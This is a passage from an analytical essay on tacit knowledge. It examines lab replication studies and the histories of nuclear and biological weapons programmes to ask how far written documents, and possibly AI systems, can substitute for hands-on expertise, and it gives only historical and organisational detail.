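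If missing know-how were the main reason for the disappointing results, experiments should have replicated more often when the original authors gave good explanations or shared their materials. Errington and colleagues found no consistent relationship between replication and either form of help. This finding deserves only limited weight, because the original authors could explain only what they could put into words, and the analysis excludes the experiments that the team could not complete, which are the ones that missing knowledge is most likely to have stopped.

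Explanations offered only after a replication fails also deserve suspicion. In one of the project's studies, the laboratory could not get all of the original cell lines and proposed similar ones, and the expert reviewers raised no concern. After the replication found no significant effect, the reviewers pointed to the different cells as a likely reason. They may have been right, but nobody had tested that explanation.

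The laser did not have this problem, because a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. Everyone knew that the device was possible and could see who had built one. In the Physics Today interview, Collins contrasts this with the early search for gravitational waves, when physicists disagreed about whether a properly working detector should detect anything. Repeating the experiment could not settle the question, because they also disagreed about which repeats had been done properly. Cancer biology falls between these two cases. Researchers can usually tell whether their cells are growing, but when a drug fails to shrink a tumour, they usually cannot tell whether they made a mistake or found a real result.

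The most convincing evidence of tacit knowledge therefore comes from cases where the result is known to be real, a group fails with the document, and the same group succeeds after personal contact with nothing else changed. The sapphire study nearly meets these conditions, but the crystal also changed. Even in such a case, researchers have to find out what the contact supplied before concluding that text could not have supplied it.

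### Disagreements that laboratories traced

Niepel, Hafner and colleagues (2019), in *A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays*, investigated why laboratories get different results. Five American research centres measured how strongly eight cancer drugs slowed the growth of one type of cell. All five had identical cells and drugs and the same detailed protocol, but their first estimates of the dose needed to halve the growth rate differed by up to 200-fold.

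Repeated measurements within one centre agreed closely, even when different scientists made them, so clumsy handling was not the main problem. The researchers had expected genetic differences between cell stocks to matter, but they made little difference. However, one centre had replaced counting cells under a microscope with a popular chemical test that estimates the number of living cells, and the two methods agree for only some drugs. At another centre, the image software was counting dead cells as living ones.

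Neither mistake involved a skill that is hard to describe. The scientists made a reasonable substitution without knowing that it mattered. Protocols usually list the steps to follow, but much less often list which departures are safe. Experienced people can judge some of this themselves, but here they got it wrong, and comparing results exposed the error.

Two years later, a newly recruited technician with no experience of these measurements repeated them at the lead centre, with results about as consistent as an experienced scientist's. Among the replication studies here, this comes closest to a beginner succeeding with a good protocol. But it did not test text alone, because the technician had training, worked in the laboratory that had refined the method, and used robots to dispense the drugs and wash the plates.

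Three laboratories that study ageing in worms had a similar experience. They needed more than a year of pilot experiments, and discussed their methods in "excruciating detail", to remove almost all the systematic differences in how long their worms lived, according to the University of Oregon's *UO's Phillips featured in Nature commentary and podcast*. Patrick Phillips, who led one of the laboratories, said in another University of Oregon article that the project had produced hundreds of pages of standard procedures. Much of the missing know-how could evidently be written down, but the scientists had to work together for a long time to find out what to write.

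### When know-how moves into equipment

Manufacturers can sometimes build a skill into a machine, so nobody needs to write it down. Dennis's example is the cyclotron, a particle accelerator that Ernest Lawrence invented at Berkeley. Lawrence's group published many papers about early cyclotrons, yet other laboratories often could not build one without one of his students. When Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success. Dennis doesn't count the laboratories that tried without such help, so the example is better evidence of what builders thought they needed than of how often they would have failed. Today companies can buy a sophisticated accelerator for industrial use. Machines have similarly taken over the skilled manual work of PCR.

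The TEA laser began to follow the same path while Collins was still studying it. Two Canadian firms had bought rights to versions of the design. By the time he wrote, one British laboratory had tried and failed to build the laser and had bought a finished one instead, which gave it the beam it wanted even though no one there had learned to build the device.

Collins describes other ways a difficult procedure becomes routine. Scientists talk to each other, and details that one group had kept quiet or thought too obvious to mention become common knowledge. Researchers work out why a habit works and can then state it as a rule. Or enough people learn the skill in person that it no longer seems special, even though nobody has written it down. In that last case, a technique may look easy because everyone in the field learned it as a student, yet still be hard for an outsider who has only the paper.

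A machine has to be for sale, and it usually takes over only one procedure. The user still has to prepare what goes into it, notice when something has gone wrong and decide what the result means. But where a purchased machine does the delicate part, old evidence about how hard the technique was to learn is no longer a good guide to how hard it is to use. Laboratory robots and the AI systems that run them could take over the delicate part of more procedures.

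### Which gaps better documents could fill

Simple omissions are the easiest to fix. The original scientists could have listed catalogue numbers and quantities in the cancer papers, and many supplied them when asked. A document-augmented agent can help only if those details appear somewhere, such as in a supplement, a manual or an earlier paper. For one experiment, Errington and colleagues followed the references and still found no detailed protocol for some steps, so the replicating laboratory used its own standard approach. An AI system could also suggest a standard approach, which would help a novice more than an experienced laboratory, but it would be no better able to determine whether the original scientists had used the same one.

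Collins suggests that scientists also report in their papers how hard the work is, including how many attempts they needed before their first success, how long each attempt took, and how many they still need now. This would take only a few sentences and would give readers some idea of when to persevere and when to suspect a mistake. He thinks scientists rarely include this information because admitting to difficulty looks like weakness.

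Details that nobody has recognised as important are much harder to write down. *Hidden*, a 2024 paper on gaps in research reporting, gives the example of a worm laboratory where it turned out to matter whether the room had a window. Researchers could record far more about their surroundings, but readers would then have hundreds of details and no way to tell which ones matter. If laboratories kept such records, comparing them across many laboratories might reveal a pattern, and AI could help with that.

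Collins puts matters of degree, such as the right amount of grease on a thread, in a separate class of knowledge that people convey by pointing and demonstrating, because words, diagrams and photographs are not enough. Video might work better, but neither of his studies tested it.

Visits also let people get answers to their own questions, which a fixed document cannot provide. Checkhov looked at what the Glasgow group was doing and suggested changes, and the laser builders telephoned their contacts when a first attempt failed. In this way, an AI system that responds to a user's description or photograph is more like a colleague on the telephone than a paper. But the colleagues who helped had working lasers of their own. An AI system that has read everything about a technique is more like the intermediaries who knew all the particulars but had never built a laser. Collins heard of only two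 attempts to learn from such intermediaries, and does not say what the intermediaries were unable to explain.

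## Histories of nuclear weapons programmes

Several countries set out to build an atomic bomb after another country had already built one, and some had that country's plans. Their programmes, with thousands of staff and government backing, are a much larger test of written knowledge than Collins's study of the TEA laser. If text could replace experience, a country with a detailed description of a working bomb should have built its own much faster than the inventors did.

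### The uninvention thesis

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, challenged the common view that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented because the knowledge of how to make them will always exist. They argued that documents and textbooks will survive, but tacit knowledge exists only in people, so a new programme must either learn it from someone who has it or work it out again.

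If all design work stopped for long enough, the last people with experience would die without training successors. A country that later wanted the bomb would have to reinvent part of the technology rather than simply copy what the old documents described, and this might be as hard as the original invention. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), which includes a later version of his article with Spinardi, gives two generations as an example of a long enough pause.

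They called this uninvention only "in an important (though qualified) sense", and their caveats are substantial. Everyone would still know that a bomb is possible, which makes people more willing to persevere. Britain's first test, in 1952, helped persuade the French that the project was not beyond them. Engineers could bring relevant skills from civilian nuclear power and from other military work. MacKenzie and Spinardi also could not rule out that a group content with a crude weapon might avoid much of the work that governments had done.

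"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) draws on the wartime history of Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first bombs, the later spread of the bomb to other countries, and interviews with nearly fifty current or retired members of weapons laboratories.

Physicists badly underestimated the work at Los Alamos. In the newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to join the laboratory because its task would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had not taken seriously. Knowing the physics was therefore not enough, but this doesn't show that the rest was tacit, because some of what the physicists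 lacked may have been codified knowledge from other disciplines. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, though they think the historical record suggests that the missing knowledge was tacit.

### Starting from another country's plans

The table gives MacKenzie and Spinardi's approximate dates for the first five countries to test a bomb.

| Country | Work began | First test | Significant contact with an earlier design team | Tried to copy an earlier design |
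|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No | No evidence of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | No | No evidence of it |

Every later programme took longer than the first one. The Soviet programme did so even though Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the design at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American bomb. The Soviet team decided that copying it would be safer than relying on their own design. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, initially asked for 70 people and had to explain why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. He later wrote that Soviet scientists and engineers "had to do all the same calculations and experiments".

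The documents saved some work by giving the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer alternatives than the Americans had. The repeated calculations do not prove that anything was missing from the documents, because a careful team would check material from a spy even if it were complete. Most of the four years may have had little to do with the design, since, as Dennis points out, the Soviet Union still had to create an entire nuclear industry to carry out the plans.

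Britain's bomb programme drew on people as well as documents. More than twenty members of a British mission had worked across the divisions of Los Alamos. When American law ended the collaboration in 1946, the written records stayed behind, so the returning scientists helped to compile a manual from memory. They hoped it would spare them "all the laborious Los Alamos work". Klaus Fuchs, whose colleagues did not yet know he was a Soviet spy, was especially useful because he had taken documents with him.

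The hope was largely disappointed. The scientists could list the bomb's parts but knew much less about how to make them. Under a 1944 plan, an atomic research establishment would have had fewer than 400 staff. Not counting industrial workers, the programme had more than 5,000 staff by the start of 1952, over 1,000 of whom worked on the weapon. The bomb that Britain tested was also not a copy, because the team had changed the design twice.

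If contact with experienced people were decisive, Britain should have been quicker than the Soviet Union, but it took about a year longer. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute this partly to money and partly to other British organisations' reluctance to release skilled staff. That is plausible, but the same kind of explanation could account for the delays they attribute to missing know-how.

China had limited help from the Soviet Union, which trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers and promised a prototype bomb but never delivered it. Chinese scientists remembered the visiting Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When the designers departed in 1960, they left behind shredded papers that the Chinese could still read. China tested a bomb four years later, after about nine years of work.

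Pakistan would be the best test of whether a design is enough, but its programme was secret, and nobody has published a reliable date for its first working weapon. According to press reports that Dennis cites with some caution, China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints in 1982, along with enough nuclear material for two weapons. Most countries had to produce their own material, so a gift of both would have left Pakistan little to acquire except know-how. An American official quoted by MacKenzie and Spinardi compared the design to a cookbook, and said that owning one does not guarantee a cake "on the first try". Dennis thinks the gift hardly affected how fast Pakistan's programme moved.

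### Livermore's first tests

In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California. Staff with the right clearance could read everything Los Alamos had written, and they could draw on the national stock of nuclear material. Their first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed, and one left the tower that had held the device standing. A third test, in 1954, released less than a tenth of the expected energy.

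Dennis takes Livermore's failures as evidence that well-trained professionals with full access to classified documents could still lack the skill to make a weapon. Few of the new staff had designed one before, and poor relations with Los Alamos made it awkward to ask for help. But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos and was trying new ideas. Its failures show that reading about old designs had not prepared the staff to invent a new one, but they are weak evidence of whether the staff could have reproduced an old one.

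The foreign programmes, by contrast, all seem to have succeeded with their first test. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that this counts against a strong version of their view, since teams that lacked essential know-how should often have failed. Preparation time may explain part of the difference. Livermore held its first test within seven months of opening, while the countries in the table worked for years towards a test that had to succeed.

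Livermore had its first successful test in March 1955, two and a half years after it opened. That was quicker than any of the national programmes, though Livermore did not have to produce its own fissile material. Its staff had an extensive library and the freedom to fail, and they learned fast. The case fits the idea that documents speed up learning at least as well as the idea that documents are useless without experts. Nobody can tell which is right from this case, because there was no comparable laboratory without the library.

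### A delay of unknown length

Dennis concludes that a shortage of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme but makes early failures more common and the work slower and more expensive. The delay is valuable because it gives other governments time for diplomacy and economic pressure. A state with enough time and money, a civilian nuclear programme and a firm decision to get the bomb will be hard to stop, and he gives North Korea as an example.

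This is a reasonable summary of the cases, but we can't infer from them how long the delay is. Every national programme in the table had to design a bomb and produce the material for it at the same time, and producing the material usually took far more people and money. MacKenzie and Spinardi say they have no way of knowing how long the design alone would have taken, and they rule out any conclusion of the form "It takes x months or years". The table also includes only countries that succeeded, so it can't show how often missing know-how stops a programme.

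Iraq's programme is the best-documented failure. It seems to have begun in the mid-1970s and had not produced a bomb when the Gulf War of 1991 ended it. International inspectors then examined it in unusual detail. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the Iraqis had searched the open literature thoroughly, obtained relevant computer programs and bought a great deal of equipment from Western companies, but their main weakness was a "lack of skilled personnel".

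Of these cases, Iraq comes closest to a country with excellent search, good machines and too few experienced people, and its programme went badly. The lack of experience was not the only obstacle, though, because Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and other governments intercepted some of the purchases. Experts also disagreed about how close Iraq was to succeeding, so the programme may have been progressing slowly rather than stalled.

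Libya tried to advance its programme through purchases. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had worked on Pakistan's programme, apparently promised the Libyans a complete production system. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it, and notes that the country had already bought advanced weapons that its forces couldn't operate. His doubts are reasonable but untested, because the full system doesn't seem to have arrived.

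According to Carrigan, successful nuclear weapons programmes have almost never relied on foreign recruits. They have mostly sent their own scientists abroad for training, often in peaceful nuclear technology, and then brought them home. Five heads of South African laboratories, for example, had trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory. Carrigan also says that unemployed weapons scientists did not leave in large numbers to work for hostile states after the Soviet Union collapsed, though Western governments had feared they would.

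Iran may be an exception. Dennis, writing six years after Carrigan, believes that it brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist as an instructor. But if Carrigan is right about the general pattern, asking whether programmes relied on experts or documents is too simple. Although most of the people who built these bombs had never met a bomb designer, they had years of hands-on training in related work and drew on it when they read the documents. A novice with the same documents would lack that experience.

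### What designers say about their own knowledge

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American nuclear weapons designers, who had the most experience in the world and almost unlimited access to documents. By the 1990s, American designers used computer programs of up to a million lines to predict how a weapon would behave. The designers said that these programs were only approximations and that people needed judgement to know when to trust them. One designer had tried to write everything down in a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic".

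New designers learned by working with senior colleagues, who reviewed their proposals, often harshly. Interviewees estimated that a newcomer with a good background in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Dennis also gives a figure of ten years, and says that the United States had only 50 people at this level even at the height of the Cold War. The interviewees put the number at about 80 at its peak, around 1976, and about 50 in the late 1980s.

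Judgement mattered in the factories too. When a part had a small nick or scratch, the factory often asked the designers whether it would affect the weapon. In the late 1980s Livermore handled 150 to 200 of these questions a month for each type of weapon. According to one account that MacKenzie and Spinardi quote, "Documentation has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication", and production workers learned to fill the gaps themselves.

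The designers had a motive for saying that computers could not replace experienced people. Governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests, and the claim was an argument for letting those people continue testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi considered this possible bias, but found that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Neither did the computer specialists, who had the most reason to claim that their programs were enough.

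A more serious limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error. Nobody at wartime Los Alamos had designed a bomb before, and the laboratory finished in much less than ten years, so ten years can't be the minimum for a first bomb. The figure describes how long it takes to join an elite group that maintains and improves an advanced arsenal, which makes it weak evidence about what a new programme would need.

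### Forgetting, or changing form

The same interviews suggest how an established laboratory might lose its knowledge. The United States stopped testing for about three years from 1958. Older staff recalled that people came to rely on their computer programs and trust them more during this time, especially as senior colleagues left. One said that people began "to lose touch with reality". When testing resumed, it showed that the programs had severely underestimated a problem with ageing weapons. The staff had kept their codified knowledge through the pause but had lost some of their ability to judge when it was wrong.

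A longer decline began after the Cold War. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes how American officials lost interest in nuclear weapons during the 1990s, careers in the field became less attractive, and the laboratories lost experienced people. The government then took steps to reverse the decline. Ritchie uses the episode to argue that a weapons programme needs constant effort and could collapse without it. But he also thinks a disarmed state could probably rebuild its weapons if it were determined to do so despite the time, difficulty and cost.

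Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, has challenged the idea of uninvention more directly. He replied to MacKenzie and Spinardi that weapons knowledge is spread over many specialist groups and changes form instead of vanishing. If so, a count of remaining designers is a poor measure of how much a country still knows. Some of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence supports him, since they describe machinists, production workers and computing experts who knew things the designers did not.

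Knowledge gained from simulations may not replace knowledge gained from nuclear tests. A generation of staff who have only run simulations know a great deal about them, but the pause in testing suggests that they could be confident and mistaken about the weapons themselves. Without a test, neither they nor anyone else could easily tell.

Sims's point also has different implications for established nuclear powers and newcomers. If many groups each hold part of the knowledge, a country is unlikely to lose all of it when a few dozen people retire. But a newcomer has to get something from every group, and one defector or one set of blueprints will supply only part of it. Sims's reply therefore weakens the uninvention thesis but not Dennis's claim about delay.

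### The Nth Country Experiment

None of these programmes relied on published sources alone. The closest historical test of whether such sources could be enough was the Nth Country Experiment, which the Livermore laboratory ran from 1964 to 1967 to see whether a few capable physicists without access to classified information could produce a credible weapon design.

The Nth Country Experiment began with two young physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), they had little or no experience of nuclear physics. They could use any unclassified publication and get unclassified help with computing and other technical matters. Selden recalled that "you just go to the library", look under every relevant subject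 and keep going. Dobson said that what they found greatly reduced the preliminary experiments a country would have to do.

To keep expert knowledge out, the organisers let the physicists communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, according to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government records. The managers worried that an expert might give something away through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

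The laboratory had planned for one year, but the work took three, most of it part-time. The physicists believed their final design was credible without a test. A State Department notice for one of their later briefings said they had achieved a "workable" design. Decades later, Dobson recalled that James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report on the experiment, had told them the design would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima.

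Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, argues in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that there is no good evidence the physicists' design would have worked, though he doesn't conclude that it would have failed. He points out that the government has removed from the published report almost everything that would settle the question. In what remains of a critique, two Livermore reviewers wrote that the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with two of the physicists' figures, and that "confidence in the expected yield is unwarranted". Wellerstein guesses that any explosion would have been fairly small.

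The records released since then slightly strengthen the case that the experiment succeeded. They show that Frank called it a success when he introduced the official briefings, so the claim no longer depends on one recollection. But the State Department official who wrote the notice had already heard a briefing and was probably repeating the laboratory's view, which rests on calculations that are still secret.

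Even if the experiment's success had been proven, it would have been the success of unusually able people. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, and said that these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They had already learned how to do research, which includes knowing what to look for in a library and when to distrust an answer. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and had two decades of publications that the wartime scientists had lacked. The experiment tested what published text could add to their training, so it can't show whether text could replace that training.

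The experiment's participants only had to produce a design. They never handled any material, made a part or found out whether a workshop could follow their drawings. The report assumed that the imaginary country would have laboratories, factories and several hundred people to operate the plants that produced its nuclear material. Wellerstein stresses that designing a bomb on paper is a small task compared with making one. Frank did not treat the experiment as proof that documents were enough, either. He told the officials he briefed that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people thought it much harder to transfer "knowledge and understanding".

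## Histories of biological weapons programmes

The nuclear histories leave it unclear how much of the delay came from missing know-how and how much from producing the material. Biological weapons programmes might give a clearer answer. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a lack of knowledge, and of the organisation needed to create and share it, held these programmes back more than any shortage of materials or equipment.

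### Five programmes

For *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and studied archives and other historical documents. She explained on Hear This Idea that she also interviewed technicians, managers and administrators because she wanted to know what the work as a whole had depended on. The book compares two large state programmes with three smaller ones. The book's figures for time and money are her estimates.

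| Programme | Duration | Spending | Working weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | about 60 years | $35 billion | Yes |
| United States | 27 years | $700 million | Yes |
| Iraq | 20 years | over $80 million in the last five years | No |
| South Africa | 12 years | over $30 million | No |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | about $10 million | No |

The last column uses her own definition of success, a weapon that can cause mass casualties when someone delivers it. Even the two programmes that succeeded disappointed the governments that paid for them. The Soviet Union had a 20-year head start, but she judges that by the 1960s it had achieved about as much as the United States.

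Interviews are the best source on know-how that nobody wrote down, but the interviewees were describing work they had done decades earlier. They became less sure that a terrorist group could repeat the work after the interviewer took them through it stage by stage. However, people who are asked to go through a job in detail will usually think of difficulties, whether or not those difficulties would have stopped anyone.

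There is also less independent confirmation than one might expect from the number of publications. Kathleen Vogel's *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* studies the Soviet programme with similar concepts, but Vogel is Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's closest collaborator.

### The factory that had the protocols

Stepnogorsk, a Soviet factory in Kazakhstan, is the most relevant case on the value of written instructions. A Russian institute had designed an anthrax weapon and sent the factory extensive protocols and samples. According to *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, the factory still needed five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the institute came to work alongside them. Adapting the protocol to the site took three years of experiments, though it is unclear whether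 these are included in the five. The factory's weapon differed from the original.

In some ways this is stronger evidence than Collins's study of the TEA laser. The laser builders had short articles by competitors who had reasons to leave things out, whereas the factory had full instructions from colleagues in the same programme. The factory also had trained staff and the support of a superpower.

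But, as with visits between laboratories, we don't know whether the visitors taught manual skills or answered questions that a better protocol would have covered. The long period of adaptation suggests that some of the necessary knowledge did not exist yet and that staff had to discover it at the new site. An AI system could not have retrieved that knowledge, although it might have helped them decide what to try next.

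Some scientists do not consider the Stepnogorsk case unusual. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014) describes a workshop where Ben Ouagrham-Gormley presented her research. A synthetic biologist in the audience joked that "my lab was a microcosm of 60 years of Soviet failure", because communication breakdowns and "dodgy" protocols happen in every laboratory. The biologist expected better engineering to remove many of these problems. Stepnogorsk cannot settle the disagreement, because nobody tested whether a second factory could succeed with a better protocol and no visitors.

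In two other cases, experienced scientists seem to have needed years to learn weapons work. In the 1970s a new Soviet facility called Vector recruited leading virologists from the local university. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said on the podcast that the recruits took about five years to acquire the specialised expertise, even with training from scientists at an older facility. American scientists told her that they needed about two decades before they felt they knew enough, although their programme had recruited from some of the country's best universities.

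The comparison does not show that teachers saved the Soviet virologists fifteen years, because the Americans had started a generation earlier, when scientists knew much less biology. Feeling that one knows enough is also a vague standard. The Americans' two decades may be the time needed for mastery rather than the minimum, like the ten years that American nuclear designers gave for full training.

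### How secrecy interferes with learning

*Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) concludes that management and organisation constrained small programmes in the same ways as large ones, and that secrecy made the constraints worse. When a programme keeps its staff apart, someone who is stuck may not know that a colleague in another building has already solved the problem.

Secrecy also affects whom a programme employs. Its leaders need people who will not defect or talk, and those people may not be the most skilled. On the podcast, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said that Iraq replaced competent scientists with loyal ones, and that a dentist came to run one of South Africa's facilities because he was loyal to the head of the programme.

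The interviewer suggested that these programmes may have failed because dictators and cults tend to be bad managers, in which case a well-managed one might succeed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that secrecy would push any manager towards the same mistakes, and that the failed programmes had also started without the right expertise. Both claims are plausible, but the failed programmes combined secrecy with bad leadership, so these cases don't separate the effects of the two. Programmes can also fall short for reasons other than secrecy, and she blames the American programme's poor results largely on weak coordination and low political priority.

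After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid former weapons scientists to keep working at their old institutes so that they would not sell their skills abroad. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley at first thought this sensible. She later decided that it could backfire at institutes where the important tacit knowledge belonged to teams, because the money kept those teams together and their skills in use. She has tried to establish how quickly such knowledge fades but has not been able to, and she told the podcast that it depended on the environment.

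### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the only one of the five that was not a state. It killed people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with a nerve agent, which is a chemical weapon, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the failure to the same problems she finds in the state programmes, including secrecy, fear of punishment and a lack of relevant expertise. She also argues that the cult lost know-how when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons.

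Accounts differ on how well qualified its members were. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says they had no relevant expertise. Engel-Glatter, in *Dual-use research and the H5N1 bird flu*, says some had graduate or postgraduate training, citing research by the security analyst Milton Leitenberg. Both could be right if the degrees were in other subjects. If well-trained biologists failed, a novice with the same documents would probably have failed too. But if the members were effectively novices, the case shows only that one group of novices failed in the early 1990s, when they could not get help from a chatbot.

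The cult had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones, which might help to isolate the cause of its biological failures. Richard Danzig and colleagues, quoted by Marris and colleagues, suggest that biological weapons may require more hands-on knowledge. The same leaders ran both efforts, so bad leadership alone can't easily explain the difference. But the cult may have had better chemists than biologists, in which case the difference would reflect recruitment more than tacit knowledge.

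It is also unclear whether Aum's experience applies to other groups. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that, with its money, organisation and stable surroundings, Aum "operated more like a state than most terrorist groups". She infers that groups on the run would find the work harder. They would have fewer resources, but a very small group may avoid some of the problems of a large organisation, since three people who share a room do not have to pass knowledge between departments.

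### What counts as failure

Four scholars reviewed the book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, by Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016). They admired it, especially the interviews, but some of their criticisms affect how much can be concluded from the histories.

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, objected that the book does not clearly define when a programme has succeeded. Armies want weapons that behave predictably and do not harm their own troops, so a general might reject something that could still kill many people. Hymans pointed to a 1979 accident in which anthrax escaped from a Soviet facility in Sverdlovsk. He thought it might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the city, yet the book treats the Soviet anthrax weapon as unfinished at that date.

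Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that she had defined a working weapon in a footnote, and conceded that the definition belonged in the main text. She said that Sverdlovsk was an accident and that an agent by itself is not a weapon. Her reply clarifies what she meant but leaves Hymans's concern largely unanswered. An army's dissatisfaction with a weapon is much better evidence about the army's requirements than about whether someone with lower standards could do serious harm.

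Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts the South African programme as a failure because it never produced a mass-casualty weapon. Hymans notes that its main task was to supply weapons for assassinations, and that it did so. He accepts that it might not have been able to do anything more ambitious, but points out that a programme with more ambitious goals would have been structured differently.

He also asked how the Soviet programme accomplished anything if its organisation was as bad for learning as described in the book. He suggested that its size and fragmentation may have helped by giving scientists some protection from political interference. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagreed. She said that party officials and the KGB were present in every facility, and that progress came from a few directors and politicians who found ways around the system. Their improvements did not spread because the facilities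 were too isolated from each other. She added that South African scientists had complete freedom from political control, and that their director used it to enrich himself.

These answers may all be correct, but they show how easily the framework can fit any result. Political interference explains one failure, a corrupt director another, and exceptional individuals the successes. Alexander Montgomery of Reed College had hoped for a table comparing all five programmes on every factor. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought this might oversimplify, because the factors interact in complicated ways. That may be true, but without such a comparison it is hard to predict which combination of factors would make the next programme fail.

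### A small and selective record

Five programmes are a small sample, and not a random one, because a programme enters the record only when someone discovers it or a government opens its files. Abandoned attempts seldom leave a trace, so the record may understate how often people fail. It would overstate failure if it missed competent programmes that nobody detected, and nobody knows which omission is larger.

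The state programmes also differed from a small group in their aim, which was to build arsenals that met military requirements. Philip Egert, another reviewer, thought that her framework suited states better than terrorists, who weigh a slow and uncertain project against simpler forms of violence. If that is why most groups never try, the rarity of biological attacks is weak evidence of whether such groups could succeed.

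Gregory Koblentz's *Living Weapons* covers the American, Soviet, South African and Iraqi programmes and discusses Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda. Describing the book on the website Rorotoko, he recognises the obstacles that terrorists have faced but argues that biological weapons will remain a threat until defences improve. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also says that such weapons are feasible but very difficult to make, so their positions are compatible. They differ mainly in how reassuring they find the difficulty.

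Another limitation is that all five programmes had ended, or at least left the historical record, before today's AI systems or anything like today's range of commercial laboratory services existed. Lynn Eden, who introduced the roundtable, asked whether the book's argument would hold for CRISPR, a gene-editing method announced as the book was nearing completion, and how anyone would know. The histories can suggest what to look for, such as who has to learn what and from whom, but they can't show whether the argument holds for a tool that none of the programmes had.

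### Has the internet eroded the barrier?

In *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, Revill and Jefferson (2014) argue that changes in science and technology, particularly in communications, have partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge, but that it still matters. They warn that analysts who ignore it will misunderstand past programmes and misjudge the present threat.

Retrieved written knowledge might substitute for relational knowledge, since a tip that once required a visit can now appear in a forum. Forums and videos do much less to create a team whose members know how to work together.

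If Revill and Jefferson are right, the barrier had already started to fall before chatbots arrived. An uplift trial that compares AI with the internet could therefore find no uplift even though people in both groups were much better informed than anyone in the historical programmes. Testing whether the historical cases are still a good guide would require comparing people who have today's internet with people who have only the books and journals of the 1980s.

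Officials have drawn inconsistent conclusions about whether tacit knowledge is becoming less of a barrier. Marris and colleagues quote two papers by the secretariat of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. The 2011 paper said that web-based technologies were helping to transfer tacit knowledge, and that kits were making it easier for less skilled people to do work that once took significant training. The 2014 paper described a growing need for tacit knowledge in the life sciences. It cited Revill and Jefferson for this, but Marris and colleagues, who include Jefferson, say that the description bore little relation to what Revill and Jefferson had meant.

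The two papers could both be right, since routine work may have become easier while frontier research came to depend on more specialists and more complicated equipment. If so, tacit knowledge in the life sciences has no single trend, and a claim that the barrier is rising or falling means little unless it specifies the kind of work and who is doing it.

### Using the argument when it suits

Marris and colleagues think such inconsistencies arise partly from convenience. They borrow the term "uncomfortable knowledge" from the social scientist Steve Rayner, who used it for knowledge that an institution has reason to ignore because it threatens the institution's goals. They say tacit knowledge is uncomfortable both for scientists who promote new biotechnology and for organisations that guard against its misuse.

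Their main example is synthetic biology, a field that aims to make living things easier to engineer. Its promoters had attracted interest and funding partly by promising to reduce the need for craft skill. At the workshop, social scientists described how weapons programmes had struggled to transfer know-how, and synthetic biologists replied that engineering would remove many of those difficulties. This alarmed the security experts. Some of the biologists then said that deskilling had never meant that anyone could do the work. One compared it to building an aeroplane from standard parts, which still takes a large team and much infrastructure.

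Security organisations have an incentive to play down tacit knowledge because their budgets and influence depend on the threat. A senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security joked that people in his position were "paid to be paranoid". Marris and colleagues also found that the term "tacit knowledge" did not appear in any of six influential reports on biosecurity or synthetic biology. An article by the weapons expert Jonathan Tucker that discussed tacit knowledge in depth had five citations, while an earlier article he co-wrote that did not mention it had 96. The earlier article had been out five years longer, but that explains only part of the gap.

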